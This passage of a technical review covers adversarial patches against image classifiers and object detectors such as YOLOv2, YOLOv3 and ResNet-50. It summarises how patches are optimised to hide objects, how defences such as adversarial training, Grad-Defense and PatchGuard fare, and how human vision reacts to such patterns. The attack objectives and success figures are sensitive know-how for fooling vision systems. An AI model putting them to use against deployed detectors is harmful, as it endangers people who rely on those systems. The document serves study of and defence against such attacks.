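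*DPatch* optimises a patch so that the detector reports an object where the patch is. Lee and Kolter suspect that this goal is too easy to satisfy, because only one cell is responsible for the patch. Once the detector recognises the patch there, disturbing the other cells does little to further the goal. In practice, YOLOv3 often detected such a patch with high confidence and still found the real objects. Lee and Kolter instead optimised a patch to make the detector fail on the real objects, so the objective included every cell that contained one.

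They kept all colours within the range of a real image and put the patches at random positions. The patches covered about 4% to 8% of the image. Detection is commonly measured by mean average precision (mAP), the average precision averaged over all classes. YOLOv3's mAP was 55.4% without a patch, 39.6% with a *DPatch*-style patch, and 13.8% with the new patch.

But mAP also falls when a detector reports objects that aren't there, so this drop doesn't measure only the objects the detector misses. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) separated the two effects. They put a 100×100-pixel patch in the top left corner of a 416×416-pixel image, used only images in which the patch didn't touch any object of the chosen class, and ignored false detections at the patch itself.

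A new patch made for each image lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.04% to 55.42%. A white patch, random noise or an unrelated natural object in the same corner changed it by less than half a point. One universal patch per class worked about as well, lowering mAP from 76.85% to 56.24% on new images. The effect depended strongly on the class, with average precision falling from 87.59% to 42.07% for trains but barely changing for dining tables. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the score fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

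Training with one label per image therefore can't be the whole explanation. Brown's prediction is right for a patch meant to look like a toaster, but wrong for one meant to hide other objects. Using a single label probably does make a classifier easier to attack, because the patch has to change only one answer. Lee and Kolter say the toaster patch relies on this to some extent. A direct test would train the same network once with one label per image and once with all the correct labels, then make new patches for each.

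### How a patch can hide an object it doesn't touch

Saha and colleagues blame the detector's use of context. During training, a detector can learn that a railway track makes a train more likely, which improves its accuracy on ordinary images. But the score for an object then depends on pixels outside it, which an attacker can change.

To test this explanation, they replaced the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1×1 filters, which narrowed its receptive fields. The corner patch then had no effect, with an mAP of 59.55% without the patch and 59.57% with it. This result is expected if the patch lay outside the receptive fields of most objects. The test therefore confirms that the patch must fall within an object's receptive field to affect its detection, but it doesn't show that the patch works because of learned context. The change also lowered mAP on clean images by about 17 points.

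This result complicates the idea that relying on local patterns makes networks vulnerable. A BagNet relies entirely on local patterns, but a patch can change only the scores of tiles that overlap it. A detector that uses a wide area of the image may recognise objects better, yet a patch in a distant corner can make it miss them. A network's preference for small details and the distance over which a patch can act are therefore separate problems, and fixing one may not help with the other.

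A patch still has less influence on objects further from it, as Lee and Kolter found when they showed a printed patch to a webcam. A patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to hide objects, and it couldn't hide those that the detector had found with high confidence. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) therefore treat patches on an object, close to it and far from it as three different threats.

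Outdoor tests are less convincing. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes drone footage of a Jeep with printed patches on it or on the ground nearby. The researchers found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. Some photographs of printed patches showed many false detections inside the patch, but it was harder to tell whether the patch also hid other objects.

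### Stylised images

To change what networks learn, Geirhos and colleagues trained them on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The repainting kept the large shapes but replaced the textures, so texture no longer predicted the class. Networks trained this way chose shape over texture much more often.

A network trained only on stylised images did clearly worse on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs avoided this loss. Some of the networks trained with stylised images also handled noise and other distortions better, which encouraged the idea that a preference for shape makes a network more robust in general.

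In 2021, Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a preference for shape helps networks handle distortions. Networks with a stronger preference for shape weren't necessarily better at handling them. The researchers concluded that the variety of styles in the training images had produced the improvement, and that the preference for shape was only a by-product.

Neither result is about adversarial patches. Noise or blur changes the whole image slightly and at random, while a patch changes a small area in whatever way harms the network most. To show that shape bias helps against patches, researchers would have to train otherwise identical networks with and without stylised images, then optimise new patches of several sizes for each. Old patches wouldn't be a fair test, since a patch designed for a network that uses texture may fail on another network only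 because that network uses different features.

Shape bias may help protect a network against patches, but without a direct test this is an assumption. If Karmon and colleagues are right that classes with a distinctive local structure are easier targets, a network that needs evidence from a large part of an object should be harder to fool with a small patch. But stylised training leaves global average pooling in place, so a few very high local scores can still decide the answer. An attacker could also optimise a patch to produce local shapes instead of textures.

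### Covering parts of the image and pasting in objects

Another approach is to put meaningless squares into the training images. The squares hide different parts each time, so the network has to learn to use whatever remains visible. This takes little extra computation because it doesn't require optimising the squares.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on 32×32-pixel images of German traffic signs, adding randomly placed squares of random pixels to the images. On CIFAR-10, the squares raised accuracy on clean images from 90.3% to 90.9%. Under the strongest attack, the network classified only 0.1% of the images correctly, compared with none for a network trained without the squares. On traffic signs, the squares raised accuracy under attack from 1.2% to 20.1%.

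The method would have looked much better against a weaker attack. When the attacker had 10 optimisation steps for each patch, this network classified 45.3% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary one. With 1,000 steps, this network's accuracy fell to 2.5%. Training a network to ignore meaningless squares therefore doesn't teach it to ignore squares designed to mislead it.

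To weaken a detector's dependence on context, Saha and colleagues cut an object out of one training photograph, pasted it into another and blurred its edges. An aeroplane might then appear in a living room, so the surroundings no longer helped to identify it.

They compared this with a penalty during training, which they call Grad-Defense. For each detected object, they calculated how strongly its score $y$ reacted to each position $(i,j)$ in an intermediate feature map $A$ with channels $k$:

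$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right|$$

They scaled these values to add up to 1 and rewarded the network for having as much of the total as possible inside the object's box. This discourages the use of context but doesn't set a fixed width for the receptive field, so the detector can still use a large area for a large object. The table gives YOLOv2's results with the universal corner patches. The two rows for training on patches differ in how many steps the researchers took to optimise each patch.

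| Training | mAP without patch | mAP with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85% | 56.24% |
| Pasted objects | 65.67% | 60.35% |
| Penalty for using context | 76.09% | 64.84% |
| On patches, 30 steps each | 70.47% | 50.47% |
| On patches, 2,000 steps each | 64.01% | 41.55% |

Pasting in objects made the patch much less harmful but lowered the score on clean images by 11 points, so the score under attack rose by only 4 points. The penalty raised the score under attack by almost 9 points and lowered the clean score by less than one point. Training on patches made the detector worse on both clean and attacked images. Saha and colleagues say this kind of training is unsuitable for patches because each patch takes so long to optimise. The version with 2,000 steps ran for almost six days.

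Saha and colleagues made new patches to attack their detector with the penalty, instead of reusing those made for the ordinary one. But they tested only one patch size and always put the patch in the same corner. Xiang and Mittal, evidently referring to this defence, object that it covers only a corner patch and has no security guarantee. They also say that the attack was not adaptive, meaning that the attacker hadn't designed it with full knowledge of the defence. That criticism seems partly unfair, given that the patches were made for the detector with the penalty.

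Another of their experiments shows why adaptive attacks matter. Blurring each image before giving it to the ordinary detector raised mAP under attack from 56.24% to 71.53%. When they optimised new patches with the blur included, mAP fell to 53.25%, so the blur had helped only against patches that weren't designed for it.

### Training on optimised patches

Adversarial training means generating attacks during training and teaching the network to classify the attacked images correctly. The usual version uses faint perturbations of the whole image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that this gives little protection against attacks confined to one area. They tested a network that identified ten people from photographs of their faces. The attacker could change the colours of a pair of eyeglass frames covering 6.5%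 of the image. With the best version of this training, accuracy fell below 40% under strong attacks, and accuracy on clean images dropped by about 20 percentage points.

They then trained on attacks that looked more like the real threat, a method they call Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA). For each training image, they moved a grey rectangle around to find where it did the most harm, then optimised the colours inside it only at that position. This is much faster than optimising a new pattern at every position. An even faster version uses gradients to choose a small number of promising positions and searches only those.

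DOA worked much better on faces, although the training rectangles didn't look like eyeglasses. The rectangles covered about 10% of the image, and a 100×50-pixel rectangle worked about as well as a 70×70-pixel square. The network also remained highly robust to adversarial patches covering 20% of the image. This suggests that the protection carries over to larger patches, but these tests were digital and the network had only ten people to tell apart.

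DOA kept accuracy above 90% on stop signs with adversarial stickers, compared with just over 60% for the best conventional defence. The faster version of DOA reached about 85%. The test used only 40 stop signs, so each one counted for 2.5 percentage points. Without an attack, DOA's accuracy across all 16 sign types was about 95%, compared with 98.69% for the original network.

Rao and colleagues optimised the position of the patch together with its colours. During training, they gave the network equal numbers of clean and patched images and minimised

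$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p,\,x''}L\big((1-p)\odot x+p\odot x''\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big]$$

As before, $p$ is a mask that marks the patch and $x''$ is its content. $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. The maximum represents an attacker who looks for the patch that causes the highest loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

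To find a harmful position, the researchers started the patch at a random place, tried moving it by two pixels after each change of its colours, and kept the move if it increased the loss. The patches measured 8×8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and never covered the central 10×10 pixels. For the results in the table, the attacker made a separate patch for each test image, restarted 33 times and kept the most harmful attempt.

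| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Always at the same position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| At random positions | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Moved in one random direction at a time | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Moved in the best of four directions | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

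Accuracy on clean images barely changed, unlike in adversarial training with faint perturbations. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images look so different from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with ordinary recognition. But a network trained with patches in only one corner remained almost defenceless when the attacker could put them elsewhere, because it had learned to ignore that corner rather than patches in general.

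Accuracy under attack also depends on how long the attacker searches for a patch. With 50 optimisation steps and three restarts, the best CIFAR-10 network in the table was 75.6% accurate, about 21 points more than under the full attack. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.4% even under the weaker attack. Training made successful patches harder to find but didn't eliminate them.

Searching for the best position isn't always worth the extra computation. Trying four directions takes five passes through the network per step instead of one. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 passes per training patch, random positions gave the best result on CIFAR-10, with 64.3% under the attack that moved the patch in the best of four directions. This is higher than the 54.9% in the table, probably because more steps produced more harmful patterns to learn from. On traffic signs, moving the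 patch in one random direction at a time was still better.

The training used patches made for single images, but it also protected against universal patches. On CIFAR-10, universal patches aimed at one class reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 25.2%, while the network given the best-of-four training kept 90.9%, close to its clean accuracy. The trained networks weren't tested on patches of other sizes, so the protection might not extend to a patch of 12×12 pixels.

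Yu and colleagues provide a more independent test of DOA, because they compared it with their own defence and several others. They used CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet and universal patches designed with full knowledge of each defence.

| Defence | Clean images | Brown's method | *LaVAN* method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| DOA | 93.4% | 46.9% | 44.8% |
| DOA and shortening of long feature vectors | 91.9% | 68.0% | 67.3% |

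DOA helped considerably and lowered clean accuracy only slightly, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Yu and colleagues suggest that the simulated attacks used in training differ too much from the real ones. Rao and colleagues' result of 90.9% is much higher, but it doesn't show that their training method is better, because they also used a smaller network and kept each universal patch in the same place on every image, outside the centre.

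The other obstacle is computation, because every training image needs a new attack and each attack takes many passes through the network. When Yu and colleagues published their results, they knew of no work that had made this kind of training feasible on ImageNet. Their method of shortening long feature vectors needs little extra training and reached 54.7% accuracy against patches made with Brown's method. Combining it with DOA raised accuracy under the same attack to 68.0%, so the two methods seem to correct partly different weaknesses.

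## How does human vision treat a small, striking pattern?

ResNet-50 processes every part of an image at the same resolution and gives each of the 49 positions in its final feature map the same weight in the final average. The human eye, by contrast, records only a small central area in fine detail, and the brain directs the eyes and attention partly by what it knows about the kind of scene. These differences could explain why Brown's sticker doesn't make a person call the banana a toaster, but very few experiments have tested people on adversarial patches.

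### From the eye to the scene

Vision scientists measure size and distance in degrees of visual angle. A thumb at arm's length is about 2 degrees wide. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that resolution is high in roughly the central 5 degrees of the visual field, the area of the fovea, and falls off linearly further out. In the paper's experiment, people sat 61 cm from a screen and saw images 14.2 degrees wide. A patch covering 2% of such an image, as in *LaVAN*, would be about 2 degrees wide. In a corner, its centre would be about 8.6 degrees from the middle of the image, so someone looking at the middle would see it only in blurred peripheral vision. A CNN would receive it at the same resolution as the rest of the image.

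In peripheral vision, neighbouring shapes also make each other hard to identify, an effect called crowding. By a rule of thumb Herman Bouma published in 1970, this happens when the neighbours are closer than about half the shape's distance from the point of gaze. For the patch, which is 8.6 degrees from that point, half the distance is about 4.3 degrees, or twice the patch's width. Parts of a single object can crowd each other too, so a person would probably notice a colourful spot in the corner but be unable to make out its pattern.

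This protection doesn't last, because people move their eyes about three times per second and can soon look straight at the patch. They can also attend to a place without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. In Michael Posner's experiments, a cue that correctly showed where a target would appear sped up people's responses by tens of milliseconds, even though their eyes stayed still.

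Knowledge of a scene helps guide where people look. People looking for a toothbrush in a bathroom, for example, usually look towards the sink first. Object detectors learn such associations too, as Saha and colleagues found with trains and railway tracks, but they may learn them differently. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* suggests that people can learn what an object looks like separately from its surroundings, because they often see the same place with and without the object. Most training photographs show the two together. The paper reports that people who had to spot cars or pedestrians quickly were 93% accurate, compared with 77% to 88% for two CNNs of the time. This difference in learning is a plausible reason for the gap, but the gap alone doesn't confirm it.

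### Why people miss a giant toothbrush

*Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people also use a scene to judge what size of object to look for. Sixty students searched 42 computer-generated scenes for everyday objects such as a toothbrush, a parking meter or a computer mouse. Each trial began with the name of the object. The scene then appeared for one second, and the students could move their eyes freely. Afterwards they reported whether the object was there.

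Half of the scenes contained the object. Each student saw it at its normal size in seven scenes and enlarged three to four times in another seven, in its usual place. In seven more, the researchers enlarged the whole scene, so the object was just as big on the screen but in proportion to everything around it. They didn't tell the students that some objects might be the wrong size.

The students missed the giant objects more often, even though larger objects should be easier to find. The table gives the share of objects they missed in two subsets of the data, and the detectability index $d'$ for the whole experiment. This index compares correct detections with false alarms, and a value of 0 means a person can't tell scenes with the object from scenes without it.

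| Measure | Normal size | Wrong size |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, although the person looked at the object | 12% | 24% |
| Missed, among 30 objects that were easy to name | 16% | 29% |
| Detectability ($d'$) | 2.09 | 1.68 |

Even when the students looked at the objects, they missed twice as many giant ones as normal ones (first row), so the misses didn't happen just because their eyes never reached the giant objects. Eckstein and colleagues counted an object as looked at if the gaze came within 2 degrees of it. Some of the computer-generated objects might have been hard to recognise, so a separate group of 105 people named the giant objects on a plain grey background. For 30 of the 42 objects, more than 80% of the group answered correctly, and the difference in misses was just as large for these 30 (second row). The students found nearly every object when the whole scene was enlarged, so the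 giant objects' size on the screen wasn't the problem either.

The researchers then ran three object detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, on 12 of the scenes and 31 others. The probabilities they gave were no lower for the giant objects than for the normal-sized ones. This fits their training, in which they learn to recognise objects at a range of sizes but don't have to compare the size of one object, such as a toothbrush, with that of another, such as a sink.

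The comparison is less direct than the paper's title suggests. People viewed a scene for one second, then rated on a ten-point scale how confident they were that the object was present or absent. For the detectors, Eckstein and colleagues took the highest probability for any box that overlapped the object. The detectors could recognize 80 kinds of object, which included only three of the 14 used in the experiment. All three detectors date from 2017 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show how the vision-language models of 2026 treat an object of the wrong size.

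### A failing or a filter?

Eckstein and colleagues argue that people miss giant objects because of a useful strategy. The brain gives priority to objects of a likely size, which lets it quickly dismiss things that merely resemble the target. They suggest that it may use the scene as a prior probability, meaning a judgement of what is likely before it has examined the object itself. In terms of odds, with $e$ for what the object looks like,

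$$\frac{P(\text{phone}\mid e)}{P(\text{other}\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid\text{phone})}{P(e\mid\text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{phone})}{P(\text{other})}$$

To use invented numbers, suppose the appearance of a dark rectangle near a hand is 20 times as likely if the object is a phone as if it is something else. If the object is the right size for a phone, the prior odds might be 1 to 4, and the final odds are 5 to 1 in favour of a phone. If it is far too large, the prior odds might be 1 to 400, and the final odds are 20 to 1 against. A person following this rule would miss a real giant phone, because it would get the same odds of 20 to 1 against.

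In one such case among the researchers' photographs, Faster R-CNN assigned a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was about five times as large as the hand. Sixty other people saw this photograph, four more in which the detector had made similar mistakes, and five that contained the target. They rarely mistook the lookalikes for the target.

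This supports the idea of a filter, but the test was small and favoured people. The researchers chose the five photographs because the detector got them wrong, so the results don't show how often it makes such mistakes. A red box marked the object, so people only had to judge it, not find it. The test also didn't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between a keyboard and a phone, such as the keys.

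Whether the filter helps overall depends on how often people meet wrong-sized lookalikes and how often they meet wrong-sized real objects. Eckstein and colleagues reasonably assume that wrong-sized real objects are rare. They also expect the filter to help people more than it would help detectors, because blur and crowding make objects away from the fovea easy to confuse. So the filter may partly make up for a weakness that CNNs don't have.

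In UC Santa Barbara's *In Plain Sight*, a news article about the study, Eckstein says that "your brain automatically ignores" things at the wrong scale. But the students missed fewer giant objects towards the end of the experiment, so people can adjust what they ignore when a setting turns out to be unusual. The detectors couldn't adapt this way because their weights were fixed.

The same filter might help people discount an adversarial patch. Brown and colleagues designed their patch to work at many sizes, but a toaster smaller than a banana doesn't fit a normal kitchen table. This is only an inference, because the experiment measured how often people missed real objects that were too large. An attacker could also choose a patch of the right size for the scene.

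### A striking item can capture attention

A striking item can distract people from what they are looking for. In the early 1990s, Jan Theeuwes had people search for the one item with a different shape. They took longer when another item had a different colour, although they knew that colour was irrelevant. This effect is called attentional capture, and it depends on the task. In 1994, William Bacon and Howard Egeth found that the odd colour no longer slowed people down when they had to look for one particular shape instead of anything that stood out.

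Capturing someone's gaze may also differ from capturing their covert attention. PsyPost's *Attractive faces draw our gaze but fail to hijack our hidden attention* describes an experiment in which people had to identify shapes while pictures of faces and everyday objects flashed up. When 30 people were free to look around, their eyes went to the faces more often than to the objects. According to the headline, the faces did not capture covert attention. This is a news report about faces, so it is weak evidence about abstract, colourful patches.

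People who are attending to one thing can also miss another. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. So a striking patch could make a person overlook a plain object next to it, especially at a brief glance or when busy with something else. But overlooking a banana is a different mistake from taking it for a toaster, which none of these experiments made people do.

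### Adversarial images can influence people

Some adversarial images change what people report seeing. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten CNNs at once, hoping the changes would also fool people. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image towards its edges, much as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so people could see the changes but could still recognise the object given enough time.

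Thirty-eight people then saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten random black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. They had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which made the image just as noisy but hardly affected the networks.

Each person took part in up to three versions of the test, which gave 91 combinations of person and class pair. In 69 of these, the person was less accurate on the adversarial images than on the clean ones, and in 61, less accurate than on the images with upside-down changes. In another condition, both answers on offer were wrong. For example, the researchers might show an aeroplane with changes designed to make networks see a dog, and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the class the changes targeted more often than chance, so the changes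 did more than make the images harder to see.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment. The adversarial changes raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down ones. In a similar test with only cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%. The researchers point out that the changes may simply have hidden parts of the animals.

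Three further experiments therefore used much fainter changes, of 2 to 16 steps, with almost 400 people in each. People looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Their choices agreed with the networks' answers about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Networks that relied more on shape matched people's choices better.

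These results show that people are sensitive to some of the same details as networks, but not that the details fool them. A person can pick the more catlike of two versions of a truck photograph without seeing a cat in either. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers under ordinary conditions depend mainly on the original content of the image, while the networks' answers depend mainly on the added changes.

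Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with more time resist the attack because of feedback in the brain. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and a brief glimpse leaves little time to use the feedback. The networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked had only feedforward connections. The researchers also say that people might remain vulnerable even with unlimited time, but to attacks that nobody can find by optimising against feedforward networks.

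*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a model that combines predictions from several resolutions. After changes of at most 8 steps per pixel, both the model and most people mistook a picture of a house for a road. This makes it harder to separate fooling a network from changing what the image shows, and the paper argues that such cases shouldn't simply count as failures of the model. As in the other experiments on brief and unlimited viewing, the changes covered the whole image, so none of these experiments directly shows how people respond to a patch.

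### Can people tell what a patch is meant to be?

One experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) used 22 images from *LaVAN*, each with a small patch in the bottom right corner. The researchers told people that a machine had given surprising answers to these images and asked them to guess the answer. People chose between the network's label and a random label from another image, with five example photographs of each class. Of the 195 people in the analysis, 87% did better than chance, and the group as a whole did better than chance on every image.

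The 87% counts someone who barely beat chance the same as someone who always chose the network's label, so it doesn't mean that people usually agreed with the network. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) criticise this way of counting. They calculated that the average person chose the network's label for 73.5% of the patched images, compared with 50% for guessing. If people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew it for about 47% of the images.

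How often people agree with a network also depends on the labels they can choose from. In another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people saw abstract patterns that networks classify as objects and chose from 48 labels. They agreed with the network about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of these patterns and offered four labels for each. With random alternatives, agreement was 49.8%. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, these alternatives included a lighter and a table lamp.

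This suggests that people often use colour or a simple shape to rule out unlikely labels, without recognising the object. The same could be true of the patches, where the wrong label was random, but the follow-up tested only the abstract patterns. People might do much worse with a *LaVAN* patch if both labels fitted its colours.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. They say that Brown's sticker looks quite like a toaster, and a person can agree while knowing it is a sticker. A classifier with a fixed list of classes can't express this difference because it must pick the best match from its list, as the people in these experiments had to do.

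### Noticing the patch and naming the scene

People easily notice most adversarial patches. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports 102 sets of answers about whether images contained an artificial patch. People said yes for 93.6% of images with a patch made by Brown's method, 37.0% of images with a patch designed to blend in, and 12.2% of natural images. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged images with an ordinary adversarial patch "natural and realistic" 19.0% of the time, compared with 80.7% for images in which the attack imitated a natural style.

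Most people in Dutta and Zhang's study failed to spot patches made to be invisible, even with a clean copy next to the patched image. So we can't explain human robustness by people noticing the patch and then ignoring it. If people still name the object correctly without noticing the patch, they must either be insensitive to the pattern or give more weight to other evidence. But the study only asked people which image had been altered, not what it showed.

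In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recorded the gaze of 126 people as they looked at simulated street scenes. Some of the cars carried patterns from five published attacks, while others had normal or decorative paint. People looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then rated how natural it was on a five-point scale. The highest-rated attack averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for an unaltered car.

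People rated an attack as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or they looked at the car for longer. One of the five attacks was meant to avoid human attention, but Li and colleagues found no distinctive gaze pattern for it. The task probably influenced where people looked, since judging whether a car looks natural means examining its paint. The patterns also covered parts of the car, so the study doesn't show whether a patch beside an object draws the eyes away from it.

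People can notice a patch without naming the whole scene after it. A person asked what is in Brown's photograph can answer "a banana and a sticker that looks like a toaster". VGG-16 has to split 100% among its labels, so once "toaster" has 99%, at most 1% is left for "banana", however clearly the banana is visible. Some of the apparent difference between people and classifiers therefore comes from giving them different tasks.

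The form of a network's answer also affects how closely its limits resemble people's. *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* reports that object detectors found their targets almost perfectly, no matter how many other items were in the picture, while a single-label classifier adapted to the same task showed limits like those of people. But the form of the answer can't explain everything, since a suitable patch still hides some objects from detectors, even though they can report several.

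No published experiment seems to have recorded people's eye movements while they named the main object in photographs containing an adversarial patch. The comparison between people and CNNs on patches therefore rests on indirect evidence. Researchers could test it directly by adding Brown's patch, a random pattern or a picture of a real toaster to the same photographs of a banana, each at the same size and place. People would see the photographs for 63 milliseconds or without a time limit, and would either give a single name or list everything they saw. If the patch captures attention, people should miss the banana more often with the patch than with the random pattern. If it affects people as it does a network, those giving one name should say "toaster" more often with the patch than with the picture of a real toaster.

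## What if each region's influence is limited inside the network?

Nothing in ResNet-50 limits how much one position of its last grid can add to a class's score. A defence can limit a patch's influence by capping the scores or features at each position, or by narrowing the receptive fields so that the patch affects fewer positions. Some of these defences have a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the answer. Others have only test results, which depend on how strong the attacks were.

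### Surviving an attack and having a proof

A test of a defence can be very misleading unless it uses an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Local Gradient Smoothing, for example, smooths the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ most, on the assumption that a patch has sharper contrasts than its surroundings. When Yu and colleagues included the smoothing in the optimisation of their patches, the defended ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was 1.0%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended network. Avoiding sharp contrasts had made the patches only slightly less effective. In 2020, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* reported that simple white-box attacks broke most of the defences that clean up an image before the network classifies it.

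Even a good adaptive attack shows only what one attacker achieved. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which there is a proof that the network answers correctly against every patch up to a stated size. An image $x$ of class $y$ counts if

$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)$$

where $D$ is the defended network and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains every version of the image that the attacker could produce. If the certified accuracy is 60% for patches covering 2% of the image, no attack with one such patch can push accuracy on the test set below 60%. The true figure under attack may be higher, because the network may also withstand every patch on some images for which the proof fails.

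The proof by Xiang and colleagues covers only attacks that use a single patch, usually square, whose maximum size the defender knows. The patch can lie anywhere in the image and contain anything. Checking that an answer is correct also requires the true label, so certified accuracy describes results on a labelled test set and doesn't guarantee a correct answer for each new photograph.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* also presented the first such proof for patches. It used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values a patch could cause, layer by layer through to the output. These ranges become looser with depth, and the method takes too much computation for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, Xiang and colleagues report 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.8% certified accuracy for this method. Later defences simplified the proof by changing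 the network so that a patch could reach only a few positions.

### A cap and a reach

In the earlier example with 49 positions, the true class scored 2 everywhere and the target class scored 0. A patch that controlled nine positions left the true class with 80 points, so it could win by raising the target class's score to just above 8.9 at each of the nine. If local scores are capped at 5, those nine positions contribute at most 45 points and the attack fails. The patch would then need to control 15 positions, which would give the target class 75 points against 68 for the true class.

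The scores also need a lower limit. If the patch could push the true class down to −5 at each of its nine positions, the true class would have 35 points and the target would win with 45. Xiang and colleagues therefore set negative local scores to zero.

Networks don't always need high local scores to classify ordinary photographs correctly. When Xiang and colleagues limited ResNet-50's local scores to between 0 and 5, its accuracy on the ten classes of ImageNette fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. For a BagNet with 9-pixel receptive fields, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 73.8%. They explain that very few positions in such a network recognise the object, so those few need high scores to outweigh the others.

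A cap alone doesn't give ResNet-50 a proof, because a patch could in principle affect all 49 positions. The number of positions it can affect along each side of the grid is at most

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the receptive field and $s$ the stride, all in pixels. The brackets mean rounding up. To see why this works, slide a receptive field across the patch one pixel at a time. The two overlap in exactly $p+r-1$ placements, from the first shared pixel to the last. The network has a receptive field only at every $s$-th placement, so dividing by $s$ gives the maximum.

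A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224×224 image. BagNet-17, which has 17-pixel fields, has a stride of 8 and a grid of 26×26 positions. The formula gives 48/8 = 6, so the patch can affect at most 6×6 positions, or 36 of 676. For ResNet-50, with a field of 483 pixels and a stride of 32, the formula gives 17 positions per side. The grid has only seven per side, so the bound rules out none of them.

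The measurements described earlier suggest that a typical patch strongly affects fewer than half of ResNet-50's positions. A proof can't rely on this because it must also cover atypical patches.

### Clipped BagNet

In 2020, Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues combined a cap with narrow receptive fields in a defence called clipped BagNet. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the network replaces each local logit $z$ with

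$$\tanh(0.05z-1)$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes −0.76, 20 becomes 0, and 40 becomes 0.76. Raising the logit from 40 to 1,000 then adds less than 0.25, so extreme values gain the attacker very little.

At each position it affects, the patch can at worst give the true class −1 and another class 1, a difference of 2. If the patch affects $k$ positions and the true class leads every other class by a total of more than $2k$ across the remaining positions, the attack must fail. With 36 affected positions, the true class is safe if it leads by more than 72 across the remaining 640.

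On ImageNet, few images have such a lead. Clipped BagNet had a clean accuracy of 49.5% and a certified accuracy of 7.1% against a 2% patch. The cap limits the attacker's scores but leaves them in the sum, and 36 positions at the maximum still add a large amount to it.

### PatchGuard removes the strongest window

PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, discards suspicious scores instead of only capping them. Its method, robust masking, uses the fact that all the positions a patch affects lie next to each other, inside a window whose size follows from the reach formula. For each class separately, the defence

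1. sets negative local scores to zero;
2. slides the window over the grid and finds where it contains the highest total for that class;
3. removes the scores in that window and adds up the rest.

The class with the highest remaining total is the answer.

For example, suppose a patch can affect two neighbouring positions in a row of ten. Without the patch, the true class scores 2 at every position and the target class scores 0.5. The patch lowers the true class's score to 0 and raises the target's to 100 at those two positions.

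| Class | Total without patch | Total with patch | After removing the strongest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Target class | 5 | 204 | 4 |

The defence also removes two good positions from the true class, which still wins easily.

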